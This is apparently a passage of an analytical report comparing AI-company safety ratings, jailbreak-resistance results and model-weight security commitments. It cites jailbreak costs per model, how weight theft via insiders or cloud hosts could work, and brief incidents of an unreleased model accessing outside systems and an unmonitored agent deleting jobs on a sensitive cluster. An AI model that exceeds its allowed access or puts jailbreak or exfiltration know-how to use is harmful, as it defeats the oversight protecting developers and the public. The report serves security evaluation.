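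Relying on public information can also distort comparisons between companies that talk about safety and companies that do not. In *new page integrity*, about a list of incidents that cast doubt on companies' integrity, Stein-Perlman wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had more incidents partly because they made more public statements and commitments that they could break. He knew of none at xAI apart from Musk's personal conduct, since the company never talked about safety, but he warned readers not to infer that xAI was trustworthy. On the security scorecard, silence can instead lower a company's score, because a company that keeps good preparations secret looks the same as one that has made none.

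## The FLI AI Safety Index, which does not grade weight security

Unlike AI Lab Watch, the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *AI Safety Index* (2026), a widely reported scorecard of AI companies, has no separate security category. FLI also acknowledges that it cannot assess how much companies spend on protecting their weights. The index's overall grades are therefore a poor measure of weight security. But its reviewers also compared leaders' public messages with their companies' conduct, and their findings affect how much we can infer from what a leader says.

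### How the index works

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the first edition of the index in November 2024, covering six companies. The fourth, the Summer 2026 edition, came out in July 2026 and was still the latest listed on FLI's website in early December. It covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. It does not cover Microsoft, which AI Lab Watch graded.

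FLI's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, 2026. An indicator is a single topic, such as whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy. The indicators belong to six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators): how the company tests its current models for dangerous capabilities
- Current Harms (9): results on safety benchmarks, past incidents, privacy, watermarking and military use
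- Safety Frameworks (4): the quality of the company's published safety framework
- Existential Safety (4): plans and research for controlling much more capable AI
- Governance and Accountability (4): the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers
- Information Sharing (10): openness about models, risks and incidents, and the company's stance on regulation

Most of the evidence came from companies' own documents, research papers and news reports. To fill gaps, FLI sent the companies a 35-question survey in April 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered earlier surveys.

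Seven outside experts in AI research and governance then graded the companies. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise, using absolute standards instead of ranking the companies against each other. FLI let reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. It averaged the reviewers' grades to get a company's score in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score. Individual reviewers' grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot work out how much any one indicator counted.

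The index shares some material with the other ratings of AI companies, so any agreement between them may partly be due to that overlap. FLI took its Safety Frameworks indicators from the nonprofit SaferAI, and it used Stein-Perlman's list of companies' safety research as evidence for Existential Safety.

### The grades

The scores use the American grade-point scale, on which an A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0. No company scored above a C+ overall.

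| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Overall grade, December 2025 | Safety Frameworks grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | None | F |

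The numerical scores are more informative than the letter grades. FLI seems to round the letters down, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. FLI gives OpenAI a C on the scorecard but a C+ in the discussion of results.

Since the first edition, FLI has added companies and made more use of its survey. FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, recalled that companies at first had little or no interest in answering it, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The Summer 2026 edition kept 35 indicators from the December 2025 edition and added two, on how companies respond to major safety incidents and on military use of their AI. Between those two editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

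### What FLI could not assess

In its list of limitations, FLI says it "cannot assess critical practices such as cybersecurity investments to protect model weights" because companies rarely disclose this information. Instead, it looked at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models.

A model's cybersecurity risk is the harm it could do by helping someone break into other people's computers. FLI's example is Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of previously unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. Weight security is a different subject because it concerns break-ins at the developer itself. A company could measure its model's hacking skills very carefully and still keep the weights on a badly protected server.

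FLI surveyed companies to get information they do not publish, but it did not ask how they protect their weights. Of the 35 questions, 16 were about whistleblowing, and the others covered outside testing, the use of models inside the company, and safety practices and teams.

One question did mention weights. It was about the deepest access that any outside tester had received before a model's release, and the deepest option was direct access to the model's weights or internal activity. Such access can help testers find dangers they would otherwise miss. But it also means more people might leak the weights or lose control of them, so a company that was very worried about theft might have good reason to give testers less access, which would make its answer less impressive.

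OpenAI added a note about security without being asked, describing its rewards for people who report flaws in its systems, its policy for handling those reports, and its grants for cybersecurity research. These measures are sensible, but none shows which class of attacker OpenAI could stop.

The December 2025 edition probably had the same gap, because FLI took nearly all of the current indicators from it and describes the survey as largely unchanged.

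### Where security still enters

The index addresses weight security mainly through Risk Treatment, one of four indicators in its Safety Frameworks domain. This indicator covers containment (controlling access to a model), safeguards against misuse, evidence that the model is safe, and whether the company keeps monitoring its risks and safeguards.

For this indicator, FLI gave the reviewers a table summarizing what each company's framework promises, alongside relevant rules, including the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code agree to name the attackers their security should stop and to protect unreleased weights, including from insiders. FLI told the reviewers to treat these rules as background, so a company did not automatically lose marks for falling short of them.

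The summaries differ greatly in how much they cover weight security. Google DeepMind's is the most specific because it lists the RAND levels in the company's framework. The framework adopts RAND's goals for each level but not RAND's concrete measures, so the company decides what reaching SL3 or SL4 involves.

Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections for models that could help people make known types of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For models that could automate research, it promises to explore new approaches to security. Its recommendations for the whole industry are more ambitious, and include that companies be able to argue strongly that stolen weights would not make individuals or small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe. The summary of OpenAI's framework does not specify what OpenAI's security controls must achieve.

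The Risk Treatment summaries that FLI gave reviewers for Meta and xAI describe training, filters and monitoring but do not mention protecting weights. The reviewers may have known more about those companies from other sources. For the four companies with no safety framework, FLI could list only general pledges they had signed. Mistral's pledge mentions robust security for unreleased weights. The pledge signed by DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba includes access controls for data rather than weights.

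These summaries contain only promises and plans, and a company could get a good grade for those without having the protections in place. FLI also had to assume that companies' official statements were true, because it could not check them.

The Safety Frameworks grade is unreliable even as a rating of promises about security. Only one of the reviewer comments on frameworks that FLI reports clearly concerns weight security, and it praises Google DeepMind's sound use of the RAND levels. Yet Google DeepMind got a C, behind Anthropic's B- and OpenAI's C+. Anthropic came first for its detailed definitions, risk thresholds and threat models, and for giving a named officer and outside reviewers a role in enforcing its policy. At the bottom of the table, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got slightly more credit than DeepSeek because they have dedicated safety teams.

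### Why the overall grade is a poor substitute

Weight security can have only a small effect on the overall score, by a rough calculation. Suppose reviewers gave equal weight to every indicator in a domain. Risk Treatment would then make up a quarter of one domain out of six, or 1/24 of the total. If containment counted for a third of Risk Treatment, it would make up 1/72 of the total. A company that improved its containment plans from an F to an A would gain 4/72, or about 0.06 points. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is 0.38 points, more than six times as large.

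On the same assumption, indicators that have nothing to do with theft would count for more:

| Subject | Share of the overall score |
|---|---|
| Whistleblowing (3 of the 4 governance indicators) | 12.5% |
| Watermarking, which helps people recognize AI-generated content | 1.9% |
| Whether leaders publicly acknowledge extreme risks | 1.7% |
| Containment, including weight security | 1.4% |

The reviewers chose how much each part of the score counted, so each part's true share is unknown. But a reviewer would have to count containment extremely heavily for the overall score to be a useful measure of model weight security.

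The overall score can mislead as a measure of weight security. Z.ai finished above xAI, with 0.88 points against 0.65, even though xAI's letter grade was at least as good as Z.ai's in five of the six domains, including Safety Frameworks. Z.ai came out ahead because of Current Harms, where it got a C- and xAI an F. The reviewers criticized xAI in that domain over reports that people had used its Grok models to create sexual images of others, including minors. This is a serious failure, but it isn't evidence about whether a spy could copy Grok's weights.

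Comparing the overall scores with leaders' stated estimates would also be partly circular, because one indicator measures whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and another measures whether the company has endorsed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. The reviewers criticized Mistral, which came last, for consistently playing down the danger. If Mensch began to warn of catastrophe, Mistral's score might rise without any change in its security.

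The reviewers' own opinions could add to this effect. Axios points out that FLI has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers are deeply worried about advanced AI. One of them, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis signed. Reviewers who share a leader's concerns might judge that leader's company more generously, or more harshly if they think it has failed to act on those concerns. They gave every company low grades, so they were probably not inclined to be lenient.

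Mistral objects that the index penalizes companies that publish their weights. It told Axios that customers who run an open-weight model can add safety controls that suit their needs, and that public scrutiny of open models checks the power of a few companies. Whether or not this is a good defense of Mistral's safety record, its F is not evidence of poor weight security, because the index does not separately assess how well Mistral guards the weights it has not released. Those are the only weights for which theft matters.

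A high overall score is still some evidence of better weight security. The same leaders decide how much to spend on testing, governance and security, so a company careful in one area may be careful in the others. But Google DeepMind, which comes third in the index, could be an exception because it has access to Google's infrastructure.

### Leaders' messages and companies' conduct

FLI concludes that the reassuring public messages from leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI do not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". If that is generally true, a leader's warnings about AI might also be a poor guide to how well the company protects its weights.

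Most of the evidence that FLI gives for this conclusion concerns politics:

- **Google DeepMind:** Reviewers saw a difference between what Hassabis conveys in public and how Google behaves politically. They described the company as "largely uncooperative on policy".
- **OpenAI:** The company opposed SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. It also reversed its position on legislation in Illinois within a month, and reviewers noted its connection to Leading the Future, a political fundraising group.
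- **xAI:** Musk personally supported SB 1047, an earlier California bill on AI safety, but his company has been largely silent on policy.

This is reasonable evidence that a leader's words do not predict a company's lobbying. It is much weaker evidence about weight security, because the incentives differ. A safety law can burden a company to benefit other people, but weight theft harms the company itself, so a company could fight every proposed AI law and still guard its weights closely.

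FLI's conclusion is also about reassurance, whereas a high catastrophe estimate is closer to a warning. A leader might be honest about the danger of AI but exaggerate how responsibly the company handles it. The estimate would then still be good evidence of what the leader believes, but not of what the company does.

xAI is the most relevant example because Musk is one of only two leaders who have given a numerical estimate. Reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team or was still engaging with existential risks, and they gave it an F for Existential Safety. Musk's estimate of up to 20% has evidently not led xAI to take many of the precautions that outsiders can see. It would be a little surprising if the company had taken more care with weight security, though it could have done so for commercial reasons.

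FLI did not include Anthropic in this finding, and its reviewers thought the company's engagement with policy was generally positive. They were much more critical of its record on its own promises, and one wrote that its retreat from its pledge to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". FLI reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned such pledges. So Anthropic has acted more consistently with Amodei's warnings when dealing with lawmakers than when its own commitments became hard to keep.

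Some leaders called for restraint again in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced AI and Hassabis said he would support a pause. FLI points out that these offers apply only if several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify. A company gives up nothing by making such an offer unless its rivals accept, so the offer is weak evidence of how worried its leader is.

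In a comment published by the Future of Life Institute, Krueger welcomed the leaders' gestures toward a coordinated pause but argued that they are "still not telling people how urgent the risk is". If he is right, some leaders' stated estimates may be lower than their real ones.

### FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published by FAR.AI on July 29, ranks models by how hard they are to jailbreak, meaning how hard it is to get past the safeguards meant to prevent misuse. The leaderboard does not measure how hard it is to steal a model, although its name could suggest that it does.

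FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions, using several hundred thousand prompts to look for universal jailbreaks. It defines these as reusable methods that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. It then estimated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find one.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. It jailbroke Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 for less than $300 each. Finding a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that worked in every field tested cost $58, and finding one for cyberattacks alone cost $24.

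FAR.AI warns that even the two best models are not certified as secure. The test covered a representative set of known methods, and the estimates assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

These results come from direct tests, so they are better evidence of how a model behaves than a grade for a company's documents. According to FAR.AI, other developers already use defenses against every weakness it found, so a company whose model broke for $58 could have done much better without a scientific breakthrough. Its failure to do so is hard to reconcile with Musk's warnings, unless he thinks misuse by customers accounts for little of the danger.

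But none of this shows how well the four companies protect their weights, because safeguards against jailbreaks do not stop anyone from copying them. Different teams may be responsible for the two kinds of protection. Google DeepMind could have excellent weight security despite Gemini's poor result, and Anthropic's good result does not mean that Claude's weights would be hard to steal.

Strong safeguards can make weight security more important. RAND's reference attacker for SL2 has up to $10,000, which is less than the $14,000 or more that FAR.AI estimates finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 would cost. If Anthropic's security were only at SL1, stealing the model might be cheaper than getting past its safeguards. This comparison is rough, because RAND's figure is the budget for a whole operation, FAR.AI's estimate depends on its own tools, and a thief would also have to pay for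 the computing power to run the model. By contrast, someone who wants dangerous answers from Grok 4.5 has little reason to steal it, because they can get those answers for $58.

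## SaferAI's ratings of what companies promise

SaferAI, whose indicators FLI borrowed, rates safety frameworks in much more detail. It gives separate scores for containment, which means security that stops thieves from taking a model and stops the model from copying itself elsewhere. These scores measure how clearly companies have promised to protect their weights, not how well they protect them.

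### How SaferAI scores a framework

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. It adapts the criteria from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and groups them into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governance.

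A company gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% for exemplary treatment, with five possible scores in between. Saying "we will" scores higher than saying "we may consider". The standard is deliberately high. The median company scored 18%, and a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would get only 51%.

The researchers read only the frameworks, so a company gets no credit for protections it describes elsewhere or keeps secret. They also checked whether a company describes a process, not how good the process is. A company could score well for setting a threshold even if it were so high that a dangerous model would fall below it.

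Containment appears in two of the four parts. Under risk analysis, SaferAI asks whether a company sets a goal for how secure a model must be once it has a given dangerous capability. Under risk treatment, it asks what security measures the company will use, whether there is evidence that they are sufficient, and whether outsiders will verify this.

Security goals and security measures both count for little in SaferAI's total, so a company with the best security promises in the industry could still rank near the bottom. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) reproduces some of SaferAI's scoring weights. Security goals make up 35% of a group of criteria, which makes up 30% of a section, which makes up 65% of risk analysis. Risk analysis is 25% of the total, so security goals are 0.25 × 0.65 × 0.30 × 0.35, or about 1.7%. Security measures probably count for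 more. If mitigations made up half of risk treatment, and containment made up a third of those, measures would add about 4%, for roughly 6% altogether.

### The scores

| Company | Total score | Main containment scores |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Goals below 50%, measures 40% |
| OpenAI | 33% | Goals 10%, measures 40% |
| G42 | 24% | Goals 90% |
| Meta | 21% | Goals 75%, measures 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Goals 75% |
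| Microsoft | 18% | Measures 49% |
| Amazon | 18% | Measures 74% |
| xAI | 16% | Measures 0% |

The other four companies were NVIDIA (16%), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The table's goals scores are for goals stated in words. SaferAI scores numerical goals separately, and Google DeepMind got 50% for those because it uses the RAND levels.

The scores date from December 2025. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, Google DeepMind has raised one of its security levels, and Meta has published a longer framework, so the ratings for these three companies are based on outdated documents.

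A company's total score is a poor guide to its containment scores. OpenAI came within a point of first place overall but had the lowest score for security goals, because it did not say how much protection would be enough. Amazon had the highest score for measures despite a total of only 18%. Its framework has nearly three pages on security and names specific encryption standards. Amazon and Microsoft sell cloud computing and have to describe their security to customers anyway, so their good scores may reflect their business more than fear of catastrophe.

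G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, had the highest score for security goals, but SaferAI had helped to write its framework.

A company's rank can also change quickly. Semafor reported that Google DeepMind scored twice as high as Meta in October 2024 but fell behind it in the next round of ratings. Part of this shift may be due to a change in SaferAI's method. In the first round, SaferAI considered all of a company's public documents, including research papers, but it later considered only the frameworks.

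### What the companies promise now

Of the 12 company frameworks covered in the December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), 11 promise some protection for model weights. The exception is the framework of Naver, a South Korean internet company. Only eight include conditions for halting development. METR counted whether a framework covered a subject, not how well. NVIDIA's framework is one of the 11 because of a sentence that promises to allow only essential staff access at first and to follow "rigorous security protocols".

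**Google DeepMind**'s promises are the easiest to place on the RAND scale. Version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* came out in April 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, it still recommends SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it, but raises the recommendation from SL2 to SL2+ for models that could give dangerous help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation.

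*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that SL2+ adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states. SL2+ is not one of RAND's levels.

**Anthropic** repeats its ASL-3 commitment in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8. An earlier version listed the attackers that ASL-3 security should stop, including criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programs that attack many targets without singling out Anthropic. SL3 should also stop most of these kinds of attacker.

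For models that automate research, Anthropic promises to complete ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It does not promise that the research will succeed. It also promises to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by insiders. SL4 remains a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic will not commit to following it alone.

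The one important exception is if Anthropic had such a model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. It would then delay development as needed until it had a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe was contained. It could end the delay once it no longer believed it had a significant lead.

**OpenAI** requires security controls for any model that reaches the High threshold in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*. METR lists six areas that these controls cover, including access management, layered defenses, and auditing. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI requires further safeguards during development, even for a model it never plans to release, but it has not specified them (*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*). In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and Europe, but kept the *Preparedness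 Framework* as the basis of its approach.

**Meta and xAI** say less. Under its 2025 framework, Meta limits access to a model at its Critical threshold to a small number of experts and promises to protect it against theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The condition that protection be commercially practicable could excuse almost any shortcoming. xAI says its security is sufficient to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. If it could stop even a well-funded criminal gang, xAI would have roughly SL3 protection. But the company gives no details that would let anyone judge the claim, which explains its score of 0% for measures.

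**Microsoft** is more specific than either. It promises to protect high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insiders. For critical-risk models, it expects to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave a network. RAND associates such limits with SL4, so Microsoft has described fairly advanced security even though Nadella has said little about catastrophe.

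DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had published no framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, had promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish one, as Stelling and colleagues note. Zhang supports a prohibition on superintelligence, but his company, Z.ai, has not published even a basic plan for protecting its weights.

### An example: a model that automates AI research

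Suppose Google DeepMind is training a model that may soon be able to do the work of its researchers. The company tests its models for early signs of dangerous capabilities. It sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, so it knows when a model might reach that level before the next round of tests.

The critical level in this case is AI that can fully automate AI research and development at a competitive cost. If a model reaches it, Google DeepMind has to prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company's safeguards for such a model apply to high-risk internal uses as well as to public release. The recommended security level is SL4.

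This is one of the clearest security promises in the industry, but important parts of it are unspecified. Google DeepMind defines the threshold in words and gives no test score that would determine whether a model has crossed it. It also has not fixed the measures for SL4 and expects them to change substantially. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear whether anyone inside the company could halt a deployment against its executives' wishes.

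The timing is a more serious problem. An alert might come only one round of testing before the model reaches the critical level, while the hardware and buildings needed for strong security can take years to prepare. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some protections before models reach its thresholds, but that statement is too general to set a deadline for SL4.

The previous version of Google DeepMind's framework also said that SL4 for this threshold "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". If one major rival refused, Google DeepMind could stay at a lower security level without clearly breaking its commitment.

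Anthropic defines the equivalent threshold more precisely than Google DeepMind. A model crosses it if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if models normally became 9 times better in a year by some measure of effective computing power, they would have to become about 81 times better (9 × 9). But Anthropic doesn't name a security level that it will reach unilaterally when this happens, so its response is less clear than Google DeepMind's. Both companies make SL4 depend on what other companies do.

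### Are these promises evidence of belief?

Writing a promise costs a company almost nothing until its models reach the threshold and it keeps its word. Suppose, using invented figures, that SL4 would cost $1 billion, there is a 50% chance of reaching the threshold, and there is a 20% chance that the company would then pay for SL4 instead of revising the policy or pointing to a competitor. The expected cost of the promise is 0.5 × 0.2 × $1 billion = $100 million. If the chance of keeping the promise were 80%, the expected cost would be $400 million. An escape clause lowers that chance, which makes the promise weaker evidence that a leader believes the danger is serious, because a leader who sees little danger could also make a promise that will probably never bind.

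The companies' record gives some reason for suspicion. Several have weakened their pledges to pause, and Stelling and colleagues describe how xAI dropped specific limits on dangerous capabilities that were in a draft of its framework. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded those limits, and in August it published a final framework without them.

Promises about security have held up better than promises to pause. Google DeepMind has raised its standard for misuse, and Anthropic has kept its ASL-3 commitment through several revisions. This may be because security also protects a company's business, while a pause mostly helps its competitors. If so, the better record on security is weak evidence of what the leaders believe.

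OpenAI had written that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. But in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, its models were reaching that threshold for hacking while it was still preparing the new version. OpenAI tightened network access and permissions on its research systems, and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a training method based on trial and error. The pause is much better evidence of concern than the framework, because it delayed valuable work. However, OpenAI acted after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during a test, so the incident may have influenced it more than the promise did.

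One advantage of a specific promise as evidence is that people can catch a company breaking it. xAI had committed to share test results, so outsiders noticed when it released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. A broken promise about weight security is much harder to notice, because outsiders can't see when a company has skipped a security measure, and even a successful theft might stay secret.

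Employees and auditors can see more. Anthropic promises to share its full risk reports with at least 200 employees and to protect staff who report violations of the policy. A false claim about security would therefore be risky, because many employees could expose it. Anthropic will also commission a yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but the review won't cover whether the results were good.

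Critics doubt that the policy still commits Anthropic to much. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that the 2026 rewrite broke promises that people had relied on for important decisions. He also objects, on his blog TheZvi, that Anthropic promises to make good arguments for safety and then decides for itself whether they are good. This criticism is fair for the sections on future models, but it applies less to the ASL-3 commitment, which at least rules out weakening existing protections.

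California's SB 53 makes the evidence harder to interpret. It requires large developers to have frameworks, so having one no longer suggests unusual concern. The state can also fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. The fine is small for companies of this size, but lawyers may still advise them to keep their promises vague. OpenAI's 10% rating for security goals could therefore reflect legal caution as much as a lack of worry.

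Promises about SL4 and above would be the most revealing, because the commercial case for that level of security is weaker. An unconditional promise to reach SL4 by a fixed date, whatever competitors did, would be expensive to keep, and breaking it would be embarrassing. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind has made such a promise, although Amodei has given a much higher estimate of the danger than Hassabis has been willing to state.

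## Checks on what companies claim to have in place

Safety frameworks mostly concern models that companies have not yet built. In 2025, four companies made claims about the protection they already had, which outsiders could test more precisely.

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it cannot do anything very dangerous, or because safeguards prevent harm. The leading companies relied on the first argument until May 2025. Over the next three months, Anthropic (Claude Opus 4), OpenAI (ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5), Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Deep Think) and xAI (Grok 4) switched to the second, because their best models might help extremists make biological weapons. If a company's security was too weak to keep extremists from stealing the weights, its case for safety now failed by its own reasoning, whatever one thinks about more distant catastrophes.

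### Stein-Perlman's audit

In August 2025, Stein-Perlman checked these claims in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* and summarized his findings on AISafetyClaims.org. He used SL3 as his standard because criminals who stole one of these models might publish it.

| Company | Attackers it claimed to stop | Evidence it gave | His verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Most attackers, including organized cybercrime groups and corporate spies | A description of its controls | Adequate if true, but with a dubious exception for insiders |
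| OpenAI | None named | Nothing substantive | Probably slightly above SL2 |
| Google DeepMind | Those that SL2 should stop | None | Credible, but too weak |
| xAI | Any "motivated non-state actor" | None | Very implausible |

OpenAI said only that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk. It seemed to believe that it met its own standard for models with High capability, but did not say so explicitly. Stein-Perlman guessed where to place the company.

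Google DeepMind made the most modest claim, SL2 security, and he believed it. But a criminal gang could probably get past SL2. So the company was saying that its model might help extremists build weapons, while claiming a level of security that some extremists could defeat. Its actual protection may have been better, since a company with every SL2 measure may also have others.

Stein-Perlman doubted xAI's claim because few technology companies are secure against all non-state attackers, and even Google does not claim to be. On the day xAI made its claim, the press reported that the company had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of conversations between users and Grok. The leak is only weak evidence about how well xAI protects its weights, but it counts against the company having exceptional security.

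He also pointed out a gap in all four companies' reasoning, which was that they avoided discussing how extremists might get a model second-hand if a foreign state stole it and then sold it, published it or stored it carelessly. Even perfect protection against criminals would not rule this out, so he thought real assurance would require SL5.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic is the best documented of the four cases. It activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. Its earlier models had only ASL-2 security, which defends against opportunistic theft. Anthropic had not determined that the new model needed ASL-3, and described the change as a precaution.

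Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of more than 100 new controls:

- Limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.
- A rule that anyone who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically.
- Software on staff devices that blocks any program Anthropic has not approved.
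- Extra review of changes to sensitive code.

The first control limits how fast data can be sent out, which slows theft because model weights are so large. At a hypothetical limit of 1 gigabit per second, a thief would need about four and a half hours to copy a 2-terabyte model. At 10 megabits per second, it would take more than 18 days, giving defenders much longer to notice. In 2025 Anthropic called its own limits preliminary and expected to lower them over time until a thief would struggle to finish before being caught.

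Anthropic had expected to need 5% to 10% of its employees in security, and reported 5.2%, including people in related roles. Outside auditors had reviewed an early design of the controls and suggested important improvements. Their review is reassuring about the process, but it cannot show whether the finished system would stop an intruder. Anthropic also listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps, so some controls evidently did not yet apply everywhere.

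The list of attackers that the standard should stop leaves out three groups:

- state programs that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new methods of attack or by recruiting an employee
- about ten non-state groups with resources comparable to a state's
- "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access.

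The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because the definition depends on access, not skill, so an ordinary engineer whose job involves those systems is a sophisticated insider.

Anthropic added this exclusion on May 14, 2025, the same month it activated the standard. Before then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the amendment minor. Stein-Perlman presumed that the company could not meet the old version, and the timing makes that plausible. He considered the exclusion serious because many outsiders can hack an employee's account and gain that employee's access.

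The rule requiring a second person's approval partly addresses the risk of a stolen account, since one account should not be enough to reach the weights. Anthropic therefore has defenses against the insiders that its amended ASL-3 standard excludes, but it does not claim that those defenses are good enough. RAND expects a company at SL3 to stop disloyal employees, so a company could meet the amended ASL-3 standard and still fall short of SL3.

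*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that corporate spies at a cloud provider that hosts Anthropic's models, such as Amazon or Google, could steal the weights without a state's backing or any new method of attack. The standard is supposed to stop corporate spies. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders, but it must rely on them to enforce those controls on their own staff.

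### What Anthropic admitted in 2026

In 2025, Anthropic said it excluded state attackers because its models would not make them much more dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives a different reason, which is that stopping such attackers, and sophisticated insiders, "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

Anthropic published a second risk report on August 14, covering the period to July 15. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a cybersecurity blog, the report again puts sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic adds that no leading AI developer can currently stop these attackers. This is strong evidence about Anthropic's own security, which the company knows well, but weaker evidence about its rivals, because Anthropic cannot inspect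 their systems and its own weakness looks more excusable if they share it. The claim is still plausible, and in December the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) covered a report that found both companies' protection against state-backed hackers insufficient.

According to the same summary, Anthropic expects the problem to get harder. The company keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to try. Models are also improving faster than defenses. Measures that make a model harder to misuse or imitate through the normal service, such as stricter checks on customers, make stealing the weights relatively more attractive.

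Two incidents in the August report show how controls can fail. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, which was accessible for about two weeks. They did not get any weights. In the other incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and automated monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor the agent. Anthropic found out because one of the agent's helpers deleted a large number of jobs, a disruption that a quiet thief would not have caused.

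Anthropic updated its security goals in October. It has promised not to weaken its protections, but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". In May it had doubted that isolated networks, which RAND's SL5 requires, were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of isolated working environments and planned to run some finished models in isolation soon, but it had done little work on the matching physical security.

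Anthropic thinks its AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, but its target date for a broad improvement in security is July 1, 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by the time such AI arrives, so it may finish some of this work early. Still, if Anthropic treated its own forecast as a deadline, it would aim to complete the improvement several months sooner.

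### OpenAI's measures for Astra

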